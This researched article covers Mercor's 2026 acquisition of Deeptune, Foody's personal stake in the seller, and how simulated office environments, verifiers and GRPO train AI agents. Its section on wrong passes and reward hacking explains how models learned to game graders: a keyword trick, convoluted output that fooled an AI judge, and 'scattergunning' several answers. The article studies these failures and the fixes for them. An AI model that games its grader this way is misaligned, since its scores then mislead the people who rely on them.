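# Mercor's acquisition of Deeptune, a startup its chief executive had backed

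## The two companies and the purchase in brief

On 9 July 2026 Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits human experts to help train AI models, announced that it was buying Deeptune, a New York startup that builds imitations of office software for AI agents to practise in. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software to carry out a task in many steps. Lazarus reported in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (2026) that Foody, Mercor's chief executive, had put his own money into Deeptune less than four months earlier, largely with a later purchase in mind. His investment drew questions because an investor in the company being sold gains from a high price, while the head of the buyer is supposed to want a low one.

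Foody (2026) disclosed his investment in *Mercor to acquire Deeptune*, the blog post that announced the deal, describing himself as an early investor and adding that Mercor was already a Deeptune customer. The post said Mercor "will acquire" Deeptune, while press coverage that day treated the purchase as complete. It was complete by November, when Foody (2026) wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor had acquired Deeptune earlier in the year. *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation*, in The Next Web, pointed out that public reporting had not established whether Mercor's board or its outside investors reviewed Foody's personal stake before the deal closed.

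### Mercor

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models. A lab first trains a model on a very large body of text, then trains it further in a stage called post-training. For much of post-training, the lab needs people who can tell good professional work from bad. Mercor finds these people, vets them and puts them to work.

Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies, gives examples of the work. Physicians rank a model's diagnoses of the same case. Lawyers or bankers write a complete legal analysis or financial model for the AI to imitate. Experts also write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking an answer, so that a grading program can score many answers without a specialist reading each one. Rubrics allow for partial credit. In the first version of APEX, a test of professional work that Mercor launched in October 2025,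 they averaged 29 criteria per task.

Mercor started as a recruiting business and moved into AI training later. Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha, former teammates on a high-school debate team in San Jose, founded it in January 2023 while they were at university. Foody had come away from a hackathon in São Paulo thinking that they could match American companies with skilled engineers abroad and take a cut of the fee. Their first client paid $500 a week for a developer, and Mercor kept roughly 30% of that. According to Contrary Research, the founders ran the business by hand from their dormitory rooms, using WhatsApp and Google Sheets, until mid-2023, when they built a program that interviews each applicant on video for 20 minutes.

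The interviewing program turned out to be what the AI labs needed. Quinn, in *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy*, traces the change of direction to August 2023, when the three students met with the founding team of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (Musk was absent). xAI had no use for human experts yet, but the students concluded that the labs soon would. Mercor first supplied more than 1,000 engineers to Scale AI, an older data company that already sold to the labs. The engineers complained of missed pay and a badly run platform, and Mercor began dealing with the labs directly. This is the Mercor founders' account, in a profile that the venture capital firm Felicis, a Mercor investor, published on its site, and Scale's account might differ.

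Scale's later troubles helped Mercor too. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and OpenAI and Google, which compete with Meta, stopped using Scale. Contrary Research lists Mercor among the suppliers that picked up the business. In September 2025 Scale sued Mercor, alleging that a former Scale employee had downloaded confidential documents on customer strategy before joining Mercor.

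In late 2025, Foody was Mercor's chief executive, Hiremath its chief technology officer and Midha its chairman of the board, according to KTVU's *From Bay Area high school friends to world's youngest self-made billionaires*. Foody signed the July announcement of the purchase as co-founder and CEO. By November 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) was calling Foody and Hiremath co-chief executives, and the two sign themselves that way in *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy*, Mercor's description of itself. It is unclear when Hiremath's title changed, so Mercor may have had one chief executive or two when it announced the purchase.

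Mercor earns the difference between what a lab pays for an expert's hour and what the expert receives. Experts received an average of $85 an hour in October 2025. Contrary Research puts the mark-up at about 35%, a figure from February 2024, while The Next Web, citing reporting by The Information, says contractors receive 60 to 70% of what Mercor bills. The two estimates are consistent if the 35% is Mercor's share of the bill, in which case the lab pays about $131 for an $85 hour. If Mercor instead adds 35% to the expert's pay, the lab pays about $115 and the expert receives 74% of it, slightly above The Next Web's range.

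Mercor's headline revenue also includes the contractors' share. Foody has said that the three-year-old company's revenue run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, passed $2 billion in June 2026. That figure is gross billings, or everything that customers pay. The Next Web estimates that Mercor's net revenue, which is what it keeps after paying the contractors, is closer to $600 million to $800 million a year.

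The more than five million experts Mercor counts are probably a pool from which it can recruit. Mercor reports paying out over $4 million a day, which is less than a dollar per expert, so most of them cannot be doing regular paid work. At the October 2025 average of $85 an hour, $4 million buys about 47,000 hours, which suggests a workforce in the tens of thousands. Contrary Research reported just over 30,000 active contractors that month.

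Outside investors have paid for part of this growth through funding rounds. In a priced round, a private company and its new investors agree on a value for the whole company, which sets the price of the new shares the investors buy. Startups letter their rounds in sequence, starting with Series A. Foody (2025) announced Mercor's Series C on 27 October 2025 in *Unlocking human potential in the AI economy*. Investors were putting in $350 million at a valuation of $10 billion, five times that of the Series B. Felicis led the round, and Benchmark, General Catalyst and Robinhood Ventures joined it. Together, the investors would have received about 3.5% of the company. The $10 billion was still Mercor's latest agreed valuation when it announced the Deeptune purchase, though it was already in talks about a round at $20 billion, which it completed in November 2026.

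### Reinforcement learning and its environments

Deeptune's products are useful only for one kind of training, reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model tries a task, a person or a program scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This cycle usually repeats many times. An RL environment is a simulated workplace where an agent can train this way. It consists of software, tasks and a way of scoring the results.

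Contrary Research uses the example of a help desk. Engineers build an imitation of the program that customer-service staff use to handle complaints, and fill it with invented customers, their earlier messages, the company's help articles and its rules on when to escalate a complaint. If a customer wants a refund for a late parcel, the agent has to find the refund policy, work out whether the customer qualifies, issue the right amount and write a reply. On an early try it may refund the wrong order or close the complaint without answering it, but no real customer is affected. An automatic grader checks what the agent did against the policy and gives it a low score, and the help desk returns to its original state before the next try.

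Tim Lupo, Deeptune's co-founder and chief executive, compares the company's training gyms to flight simulators. He told Lazarus (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz backs Deeptune’s $43M Series A to build ‘training gyms’*, that nobody would let a pilot who had only read books fly a plane, and that he thinks of a model trained only on text in the same way.

The two companies worked on different parts of the environment. Mercor's experts wrote tasks and scoring criteria, and Deeptune built the software in which an agent carries out the tasks. Mercor had also built some environments of its own. For APEX-Agents, a test it published in January 2026, Mercor surveyed hundreds of professionals and then simulated projects in banking, consulting and corporate law, where agents had to produce client-ready work. Contrary Research reports that none of that winter's leading models completed even a quarter of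 the tasks, and that the best reached only 40% with up to eight tries at each. Such results gave the labs a reason to pay for more environments in which agents could practice.

### Foody's investment and related-party transactions

Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms, led Deeptune's $43 million Series A in March 2026. Lazarus named Foody among the angel investors, along with Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, and Yash Patil, who runs Applied Compute. Angels put their own money into young companies, while venture capital firms mostly invest other people's, and the two often invest in the same round. The lead investor in a priced round normally negotiates the share price, and the angels, who tend to invest much less, accept it.

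SiliconANGLE's *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026) describes Foody's cheque as a personal one, so the stake belonged to him and not to Mercor. When one company buys the whole of another, it pays the target's owners in money or shares. Unless Foody gave up his stake beforehand, which nobody has reported, some of what Mercor paid for Deeptune would have gone to Mercor's own chief executive. This is an inference from how purchases ordinarily work, since neither company has published an account of who received what.

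A related-party transaction is a deal between a company and either someone who has power inside it or a business in which that person has an interest. The term does not imply wrongdoing. An executive who has invested in a startup may know it better than any other buyer would, and may be right that it is worth buying. But a company usually avoids overpaying because the people negotiating for it want a lower price, and an executive with a stake in the target has some reason to want a higher one. The strength of that reason depends on the size of the stake and on the price.

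### What the companies have not disclosed

Lazarus reported on the day of the announcement that the companies had not disclosed financial terms, and later accounts do not give them either. Fenwick, the law firm that represented Deeptune, published a notice about the deal that does not include a price. Foody's November post and Riley's report on the new funding also mention the purchase without giving a price.

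The form of payment is also unknown. Mercor could have paid in cash, its own shares or a mix of the two. The difference may have been large, because shares accepted at the $10 billion valuation would have roughly doubled in value on paper by November.

No published account gives the size of Foody's cheque or the fraction of Deeptune that it bought. The $43 million is the combined total from all the investors. Lazarus did not report a valuation for Deeptune in March, so the fraction could not be calculated from her article even if the size of his cheque were known.

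Mercor has not said whether its directors discussed Foody's investment in Deeptune, whether he took part in any vote on the deal, or whether anyone without a stake in Deeptune checked the price. Private companies rarely publish such details, so the silence is weak evidence of how carefully the directors examined the deal.

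## Deeptune from film dubbing to simulated office software, 2023 to March 2026

Deeptune began by making software that uses AI to dub video into other languages. It had raised $3.1 million by 1 March 2023, according to SPEEDA Edge's *AI dubbing platform Deeptune raises USD 3.1 million* (2023). Seven Seven Six, the venture capital firm of Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian, led the round. Gary Vaynerchuk, who runs the advertising agency VaynerMedia, also invested, as did George Sivulka, the founder of Hebbia, which makes AI software for searching documents. Tim Lupo and his Deeptune co-founder had met as Hebbia's first employees, according to the notes to a podcast interview with Lupo, Coeus Collective's *GaryVee and Alexis Ohanian’s Bet on the Future of AI in Hollywood* (2024).

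On an early recruitment page, *Open Roles*, Deeptune offered to dub online creators, films and television shows into any language. It was looking for a "founding" research scientist and a "founding" engineer, so it probably had few staff. Deeptune also published a programming library that turned text into speech and could copy a voice from a recording. Dubbing needs both, because the translated lines should sound like the original actor. The library was probably a way to sell parts of the dubbing system to other developers.

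In the podcast, released on 27 August 2024, Lupo was still talking about film and television. He thought everyone in the industry knew that dubbing would work Deeptune's way in five to ten years. Coeus Collective's list of topics for the 46-minute conversation includes foreign-language shows in the US market and Lupo's goals for the company, but not AI agents or office software.

### The move to RL environments

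Deeptune changed its product soon afterwards, though Lupo and Foody date the change differently. Lupo told Lazarus in March 2026 that Deeptune had built its first environment "a bit over a year ago", which suggests around the start of 2025. Foody wrote in July 2026 that the team had been recreating business applications for the past two years, which would mean it started in July 2024, a month before the dubbing interview came out.

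Deeptune may have worked on both products for a while. Foody recalls meeting Lupo two years before the purchase and admiring his conviction that environments would become the bottleneck for AI, but doesn't make clear whether Lupo already believed this when they met. A simpler explanation is that Foody was rounding. If Lupo's date is right, the team had been building environments for about a year and a half by July 2026, which a chief executive announcing an acquisition could easily call two years. Lupo's date also seems more credible because he was claiming to have been first, and an earlier date would have helped his case.

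By January 2026 Deeptune was established in its new field. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, named Deeptune among more than 35 companies selling environments to AI labs.

The reason for the switch is harder to establish. Neither Lazarus's March article nor Foody's announcement mentions the dubbing business. Demand for environments is the obvious possibility, though the evidence for it better explains why Deeptune stayed in the business than why it entered. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. According to Kourabi and Patel, Anthropic is often the first customer of new environment companies and sometimes advises them on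 building environments, which would make it easier for a small team to enter the business. This evidence comes from months after Lupo says he built his first environment. By his account, "no one really knew if it was going to work" when he built it.

### Product, team and customers

In March 2026 Deeptune was selling simulated workplaces. Lupo told Lazarus that they looked like the workspace of an accountant, a lawyer or a software engineer. Her article also lists customer-support staff and DevOps engineers, who keep a company's software running. The simulations included imitations of Slack, a workplace messaging program; Salesforce, which companies use to keep track of customers; and finance, ticketing and monitoring tools. Lupo claimed that AI could learn anything a developer could turn into an environment, from editing a video to modelling a debt-financed company takeover in Excel.

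Customers could choose a ready-made copy or order a custom one, according to Deeptune's undated product page, *Realistic training gyms for agentic AI research*. Deeptune also offered data to fill the software, as well as computing infrastructure to run more than 10,000 experiments at once. It advertised that a research team could start training within four hours instead of spending weeks building the same setup in-house.

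Deeptune's prices are not public, but other suppliers' prices vary widely with quality. Kourabi and Patel report that a basic copy of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. A lab researcher they interviewed complained that many suppliers use AI to hastily build buggy imitations that are useless for training.

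About 20 people worked at Deeptune's New York office in March 2026. Deeptune's *Build Your Role* (2026), a job advertisement from the week after the funding announcement, lists their former employers as Anthropic, Scale AI, Palantir, Hebbia, Glean and Retool. A jobs directory, hotfix.jobs' *Deeptune*, puts the staff at 51 to 200, which is hard to reconcile with the company's own figure or with Foody's description of a "small, focused team" in July. The directory also gives 2022 as the founding year, which is plausible because Deeptune announced funding early in 2023.

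Mercor is the only Deeptune customer anyone has named. Deeptune described its customers only as leading AI labs. Lazarus named Anthropic and OpenAI in her July article, but as customers of Mercor. Anthropic is a reasonable guess for a Deeptune customer, since Kourabi and Patel believe it was working with more than a dozen environment companies. Noam Brown's personal investment in Deeptune does not make OpenAI, his employer, a customer.

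### First, and how many?

Lupo's claim that Deeptune was "the first company to build an environment" is wrong if he meant it literally. Researchers have trained AI in simulated worlds for many years, and Barber and Denain mention physics simulators that long predate the current market. Academic researchers had even released an environment for office work, OSWorld, in April 2024, when Deeptune was still in dubbing. OSWorld is a collection of tasks in real desktop software and, according to LLM Stats, was designed for training as well as testing.

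Lupo may have meant that Deeptune was the first startup to sell simulated office software to labs. That could be true, but outsiders can hardly check because most environment companies keep their products private and sell them under exclusive contracts.

The number of products is also uncertain. In March 2026 Deeptune told Lazarus it had built hundreds of training gyms. In July Foody credited it with recreating hundreds of business applications. Deeptune's undated product page advertised "50+" replicas. All three figures could be right, because a gym and an application may be different things. Barber and Denain found that people in the field don't agree on what "environment" means. Some use it for a single task with its software and others for a whole collection of tasks, and one imitation of Excel can support hundreds of tasks. A supplier can also combine the same few programs in many ways,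 so Deeptune could have assembled hundreds of distinct workplaces from 50 copied applications.

Foody's version is the strongest, since it requires hundreds of separate programs. To build even 200, a staff of 20 would have had to average ten each in about a year and a half, counting the people who did no engineering. A team could manage that with simple copies, especially with AI writing much of the code. Matching the quality of a $300,000 imitation of Slack would be much harder, so either most of the copies were fairly simple or the count includes variants of the same program.

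### Andreessen Horowitz's investment case

In *Investing in Deeptune*, Mascorro and Casado (2026) explained why Andreessen Horowitz had led the March funding round. They argued that AI models were running short of good environments to practise in, and that environments would matter as much to the next decade of AI as datasets had to the last. In their view, environments turn the supply of training data from a labour problem into an engineering one.

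That last point seems too strong. Deeptune's engineers could copy an accounting program without working out how an accountant would want it used, but someone still has to invent realistic tasks and decide what counts as a good result. Barber and Denain's interviewees thought it was fairly easy to find experts for this, but very hard to manage them and check their work as production grew.

Mascorro and Casado also wrote that Deeptune's environments were "already showing up in benchmark improvements" on OSWorld and Terminal-Bench.

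OSWorld tests whether an AI model can operate a computer. Its 369 tasks use real web and desktop applications, and some tasks require moving files or working across several programs. A program checks the result, so a model gets no credit for just describing the right steps. Terminal-Bench covers work that programmers do by typing commands. Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute developed it, and version 2.0 had 89 tasks, according to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, an overview of the results.

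Mascorro and Casado cited OSWorld scores of 72.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, against a human score of 72.36%. Opus's lead over people amounted to about one of OSWorld's 369 tasks. They gave no score for Terminal-Bench.

Both results soon looked modest. The table compares them with later results from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the OSWorld team's official results; Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026); and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

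| Test | Model | Score | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% | March | Mascorro and Casado |
| OSWorld | GPT-5.4 | 75% | March | Mascorro and Casado |
| OSWorld | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | August | Yutori |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5.4 | 75.1% | March | *Terminal-Bench 2.0* |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.6% | October | Vals AI |
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | September | OpenAI |
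| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | September | OpenAI |

The lower scores in the last two rows reflect harder tests. When Terminal-Bench 3.0 was released, Claude Fable 5 completed 33.8% of its tasks, compared with 83.8% on version 2.1. OSWorld 2.0 gives partial credit. Its programs check an average of 27 points per task, and the usual score is the share of points reached, according to Steel's *OSWorld 2.0*. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% on a modified version of the test, but Steel reports that it fully completed only 41.7% of the tasks.

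The scores show that models improved quickly at the kind of work Deeptune simulated, but not how much Deeptune contributed. Mascorro and Casado cite two models but never say that Anthropic or OpenAI used Deeptune's environments to train either one. SiliconANGLE's *Deeptune raises $43M to accelerate AI learning through virtual training gyms* (2026) made the connection sound firmer than the investors' blog post, its source, by reporting that Deeptune's approach had led to a marked improvement on the benchmarks.

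The labs were buying environments from several suppliers, building others themselves, improving their underlying models and using more computing power for RL, all at the same time, so Deeptune may not have known how much its product helped. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard" to say whether customers were using its environments for RL or to produce worked examples for a model to copy.

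A model's score can also change with the test conditions, without any further training. On OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks when allowed 15 steps per task and 62.9% when allowed 100, according to Yutori. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 78.2% with the benchmark team's agent program (the software that passes a model's commands to the computer) and 83.4% with OpenAI's, according to the benchmark's leaderboard.

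Only a lab could isolate Deeptune's contribution. It would have to train two copies of the same model with the same computing power, one in Deeptune's environments and the other in a similar number from elsewhere, and then give both the test under identical conditions. Mascorro and Casado report no such experiment. They may have had private evidence, since investors often speak to a startup's customers before leading a funding round. But their firm had just bought a stake in Deeptune, and their post carries a disclaimer that the firm has not independently verified information from the companies it invests in.

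## How a copy of an office program trains an AI agent

Deeptune has published very little about what is inside its environments, but the general method is public because Mercor has described its own environments at length and several research groups have released theirs. Foody's July announcement suggests that Deeptune follows this method. He named the familiar software, tasks and scoring, and called the scoring tests "verifiers". In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a recorded talk, he also counted the documents and messages that fill a simulated company, which Mercor calls a "world".

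### What an environment contains

In an invented example, a customer of a simulated company has moved, and an agent has to correct the billing address in a copy of Salesforce. The world for this task would include the customer's email with the new address, some unrelated correspondence and a few hundred customer records, perhaps with two customers whose names are nearly the same.

Mercor's best-documented worlds are those in APEX-Agents, its test of professional work. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers took on roles such as partner or analyst, with one of them playing the customer, and worked on a made-up project for 5 to 10 days. The emails, spreadsheets and slide decks they produced became the world. The test has 33 worlds, with an average of 166 files each. In his Sequoia Capital talk, Foody describes a method that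 relies more on AI. A lawyer writes up a scenario from a past project and outlines the files it would involve, and AI models help fill them in.

The application copy holds the records and responds when the agent changes them. For *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 94 imitations of web applications that store their contents separately from their code. Their mail program can open on an empty inbox, a project close to its deadline or a large backlog without anyone rewriting it, so one copy can support thousands of tasks.

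A task is a written instruction that goes with a particular starting state. Some tasks are short, such as one in APEX-Agents where the agent has to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from a share price in a valuation model and earnings in the annual accounts. Others contain many traps. In one from Turing's *Agentic Environments*, a sales page by one of Mercor's competitors, an agent has to turn a list of sales leads into deals in a customer database. The prices are in rupees and the exchange rate is in a separate file, so an agent that overlooks the file enters every amount 95 times too large. Four of the eight names on the list are decoys that resemble other companies.

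Mercor's tasks may be easier to grade than most professional work. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a rival test for investment banking, criticises the banking tasks in APEX-Agents for being short. The tasks take a person 1.36 hours on average, only 17% require the agent to produce a file, and the typical rubric has fewer than three criteria. Vidgen and colleagues give the same figures, and explain that the rubrics are short because a single number, such as an updated profit figure, can depend on many earlier steps. That seems fair for a valuation, but bankers also spend a lot of time on slides and documents.

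For the address task, the verifier can be a short program that compares the customer database before and after the attempt. It returns 1 if the right record has the new address and nothing else has changed, and 0 otherwise. A program like this can't grade a legal memo, so an AI judge applies an expert's rubric. On APEX-Agents, an agent passes only if it meets every criterion.

Vidgen and colleagues checked their judge against 747 marks by human experts. It wrongly passed 1.3% of the items that the experts had failed and wrongly failed 1.9% of those they had passed. If an answer must meet all four of a task's criteria, a 1.9% error rate would fail about 7% of fully correct answers, assuming the errors are independent.

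### Screens, commands and programming interfaces

An agent can use a copy of an application in several ways. It can work from the screen as a person does, receiving screenshots and returning clicks and keystrokes. It can call named functions, such as one that updates a customer record, through a programming interface that often follows a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It can also type commands and run its own short programs. Foody lists all of these for Mercor's copies, while Mascorro and Casado mention the desktop and the command line in their post on Deeptune.

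A model that programs well may not need the screen or even the named functions. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on the same office tasks with different means of acting. On APEX-Agents, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 7.4 percentage points higher with only a command line than with 20 purpose-built application tools, and GPT-5.5 scored 4.8 points higher. On TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software firm, both models scored more than 20 points higher with the command line. The agents didn't need special tools to use the firm's software, but the software still had to work, because many tasks ran through its chat program and other shared services.

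Screens matter most when an agent can't operate a program any other way. One founder told Barber and Denain about business-management software that an agent can only use by looking at the screen and clicking. Mak and colleagues also recommend a fixed list of functions for companies whose security rules forbid agents from running arbitrary code.

### Why agents practise on a copy

If the first attempt at the address task succeeds and nobody restores the database, the second attempt starts with the correct address already in place, and an agent that does nothing passes. If the first attempt deletes the customer's record and nobody restores it, no later attempt can pass. Scores are comparable only when every attempt starts from the same state, so the software has to return to that state on command.

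Wang and colleagues rejected real websites partly because they could not reset them. Login checks and limits on how fast a user can send requests were also obstacles. The request limits are a serious problem because training runs many attempts at once. In the run described in *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), Mercor kept several hundred attempts going in parallel, each in a fresh copy of its world.

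The owner of a live system may also object to agents using it. Barber and Denain note that Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over its shopping agent and blocked most AI agents from its own site.

An agent trained on a copy also learns the copy's errors and omissions. Wang and colleagues' applications leave out login procedures, slow connections, links to other companies' services and rare server faults, all of which an agent would meet at work. Mercor also found bugs when it inspected its environments before the training run. The slide tool returned an empty result even when it had worked, and the PDF reader garbled tables with several columns. Repairing or working around such faults raised an untrained model's average score from 22.74% to 28.69%. Mercor estimated that a full pass of training through the tasks would have added about as much.

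### How 16 attempts change a model

Now let an agent make 16 attempts at correcting the address. They differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Two pass. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average reward is 2/16, or 0.125. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with this average. The difference is the attempt's advantage:

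advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Each success has an advantage of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, and each failure has an advantage of 0 − 0.125 = −0.125. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. This makes the choices in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the 14 failures less likely, in proportion to the advantages. The two successes have the same total weight as the 14 failures, since 2 × 0.875 and 14 × 0.125 both equal 1.75.

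The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, as *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) explains in its review of 58 studies. Here the standard deviation is 0.33, so the advantages would become 2.65 and −0.38. The division changes the size of the adjustment but not its direction.

The reward does not distinguish the useful steps in a successful attempt from the useless ones. If an agent opened the customer's email, checked the calendar for no reason and then fixed the address, all three steps get the same credit. Over many groups of attempts, opening the email will appear more often in successes than in failures and checking the calendar will not, so only the first becomes more frequent. This is one reason RL needs so many attempts.

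If all 16 attempts fail, the average is 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. Every advantage is also 0 if all 16 pass, so the model learns nothing then either. Whoever supplies the tasks therefore has to match their difficulty to the model's ability. Foody's rule of thumb in the Sequoia Capital talk is that a model should ideally fail a task on one try but get it right once or twice in 16. If all 16 are wrong, he says, "it's sort of hopeless" to expect the model to learn from them.

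A low success rate wastes computing power. A model that succeeds in 12.5% of its attempts will succeed at least once in 88% of groups of 16 attempts. At 2%, near the minimum that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted, only 28% of groups contain a success, and the model learns nothing from the rest. Larger groups help, and some interviewees were content with one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

Partial credit is another remedy. An attempt that meets six of a rubric's ten criteria then earns more than one that meets two, even though both fail the task. Vidgen and colleagues suggest that the share of criteria met can be more useful for training, although their leaderboard counts only full passes.

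### Wrong passes and reward hacking

The example so far assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes. If it wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts, an average of 0.7 of the 14 failures earn a reward, along with the 2 successes. About a quarter of the rewarded attempts (0.7 of 2.7) are then failures. This share is much higher than 5% because failures outnumber successes seven to one.

Grading mistakes are usually less harmful than they sound. If they are random, no way of failing is rewarded more than any other. The average reward is 0.05 for a failure and 1 for a success, so the gap is still 95% of its original size. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this on programming tasks and found that random errors mainly slow learning down, as long as the rates of wrong passes and wrong failures add up to less than 100%. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a model trained with reversed rewards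 on 40% of the questions still scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. A different model collapsed at 30%, so the theory is somewhat too optimistic.

Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. Suppose the verifier only searches the customer's record for the new address. An agent could paste the address into the notes field without changing the billing address. That would earn a 1 every time, just as a real correction would, so training would make it more common. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well without doing the task. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic problems in which the verifier wrongly passed answers containing the word "python". The trained model got 0.6% of the problems right, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound verifier.

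Reward hacking also occurs in simulated applications. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to write output so convoluted that the AI judge wrongly passed it. Adding a check on the output's style stopped this.

Mercor found a related problem in its own test. In July 2026, the month it announced the Deeptune purchase, its researchers noticed that models were giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) calls this scattergunning. The rubrics checked only whether the right answer was present, so a model that gave three figures was marked correct if any of them was right. If the same rubrics were used in training, they would reward this habit.

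Mercor responded by revising the tasks so that each had one clear answer, telling the models not to hedge, and tuning a new AI judge to fail hedged answers. Some older models' main scores were more than 20% lower than they would have been with the ordinary judge. The stricter judge also wrongly failed 8.0% of correct items, up from 5.3%.

In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody described how Mercor routinely checks verifiers. The company has the model it wants to improve try a task ten times and scores every attempt. Automated systems and human reviewers then check whether the scores match the task's goal. This should catch common faults, but a trick that turns up in 5% of attempts would be missing from all ten about 60% of the time. Reviewers might still find it on another task. A trick that the model discovers only during training is harder to catch, because it may not appear in the attempts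 they review beforehand. Gupta and Joshi have the same worry about published error rates, almost all of which come from fixed sets of answers.

Training sometimes exposes bad grading. Before its main run, Mercor trained a model on 32 tasks to see whether it could learn them at all. The model had trouble with tasks where the verifier compared files from before and after the attempt. The comparison software was faulty, and the model learned the tasks once Mercor replaced it.

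### CUA-Gym

Two training projects give an idea of what such environments can achieve, although neither tested Deeptune's product. Wang and colleagues, from Alibaba and three universities, built CUA-Gym in 2026. It contains 32,112 tasks in 110 environments (the 94 mock web applications and 16 desktop programs).

AI agents did most of the construction. For each task, one agent built the starting state and a correct final state. A second agent wrote the verifier without seeing the first agent's code, so that the verifier would check the result instead of retracing the steps. The two agents revised their work until the verifier gave the starting state a 0 and the correct final state a 1. Other models reviewed the finished tasks, and a strong model attempted them to filter out any that were impossible or trivial.

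For their main results, Wang and colleagues used 10,858 of the tasks, about a third of the total, to train two of Alibaba's Qwen models. In a warm-up before this training, the models imitated 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6. On OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the OSWorld computer-use test, the smaller model rose from 54.5% to 62.1% and the larger from 62.2% to 72.6%. The warm-up does not explain the smaller model's gain, because that model scored about 53% after the warm-up, slightly below its starting score.

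OSWorld is an imperfect guide to the value of the web copies. The smaller model's largest gains came in spreadsheets, a code editor and tasks spanning several applications, and the training set included similar desktop programs. WebArena, which uses imitations of websites that the models had not trained on, is closer to Deeptune's business, and the gains there were only 3.7 and 2.0 points.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the variety of applications matters, which bears on the value of Deeptune's hundreds of applications. They trained a model to imitate 3,000 of Claude's successful attempts, and it did modestly better when these came from 80 applications than from 10. Doubling the attempts to 6,000 across the same 80 applications helped substantially more. They conclude that extra data cannot replace variety, but they did not test 6,000 attempts from 10 applications, which they would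 need to do to show that. The experiment used only imitation, because repeating it with RL would have cost too much.

The largest RL runs were not repeated, so luck may account for some of the improvement. The verifiers also inspect only the final state, so an agent that wrecked a document and then rebuilt it would score as well as one that made a clean edit.

### Mercor's results on APEX-Agents

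Mercor's evidence comes from models trained on its own tasks. Applied Compute, whose chief executive, Yash Patil, was another of Deeptune's angel investors, trained the models in the early runs. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) reported in January that training on 874 tasks had nearly doubled an open model's score on APEX-Agents. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger run in February with a newer model, GLM 4.7. Foody later said that run used 1,800 tasks and about $500,000 of computing power. The model's score on corporate-law tasks rose from 4.7% to 26.6%.

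APEX-Agents has 160 law tasks, so the trained model completed about 43 and the original seven or eight, a difference too big to be chance. Mercor also seems to have kept the test tasks out of training. Foody, Vidgen and Robinson state that none of the January tasks or worlds appear in the benchmark. Foody and colleagues do not say this about the tasks added in February, but *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set* (Robinson, 2026) treats the benchmark as held out from that run.

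Even so, Mercor produced both the training tasks and the test, in the same format and for the same three professions. A model could improve by learning what Mercor's experts tend to ask for, so Robinson tried the February model on other tests. It gained 8.0 points on Toolathlon, which involves 604 software tools, and 5.7 on APEX, Mercor's test of professional reasoning without software. It also gained 7.7 points on GDPval, where experts judge work from 44 occupations, though that figure comes from a single run. The model had probably learned something more general than how to pass one benchmark.

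Training may not account for the whole 22-point gain in law. Foody and colleagues explain in a footnote that they ran the original and trained models in different agent programs. They add that the original model's program often raises scores. If it did so here, the true gain would be larger. But that program also made agents look up their tools before using them, and GLM 4.7 often got stuck repeating broken tool calls, so it might have done better in the trained model's simpler program. Testing the untrained model in that program would show how much of the gain came from training. The January run also gained most in law, which may be why Foody chose law as his example.

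Scattergunning may also have contributed, because Mercor had not yet started to penalise it. The trained model's answers were about three times as long as the original's. Foody and colleagues considered this a moderate increase and took it as a sign that the model was not scattergunning. They also pointed out that the original often replied only that it could not find the right files. Length is weak evidence either way, since adding two extra figures need not make an answer much longer.

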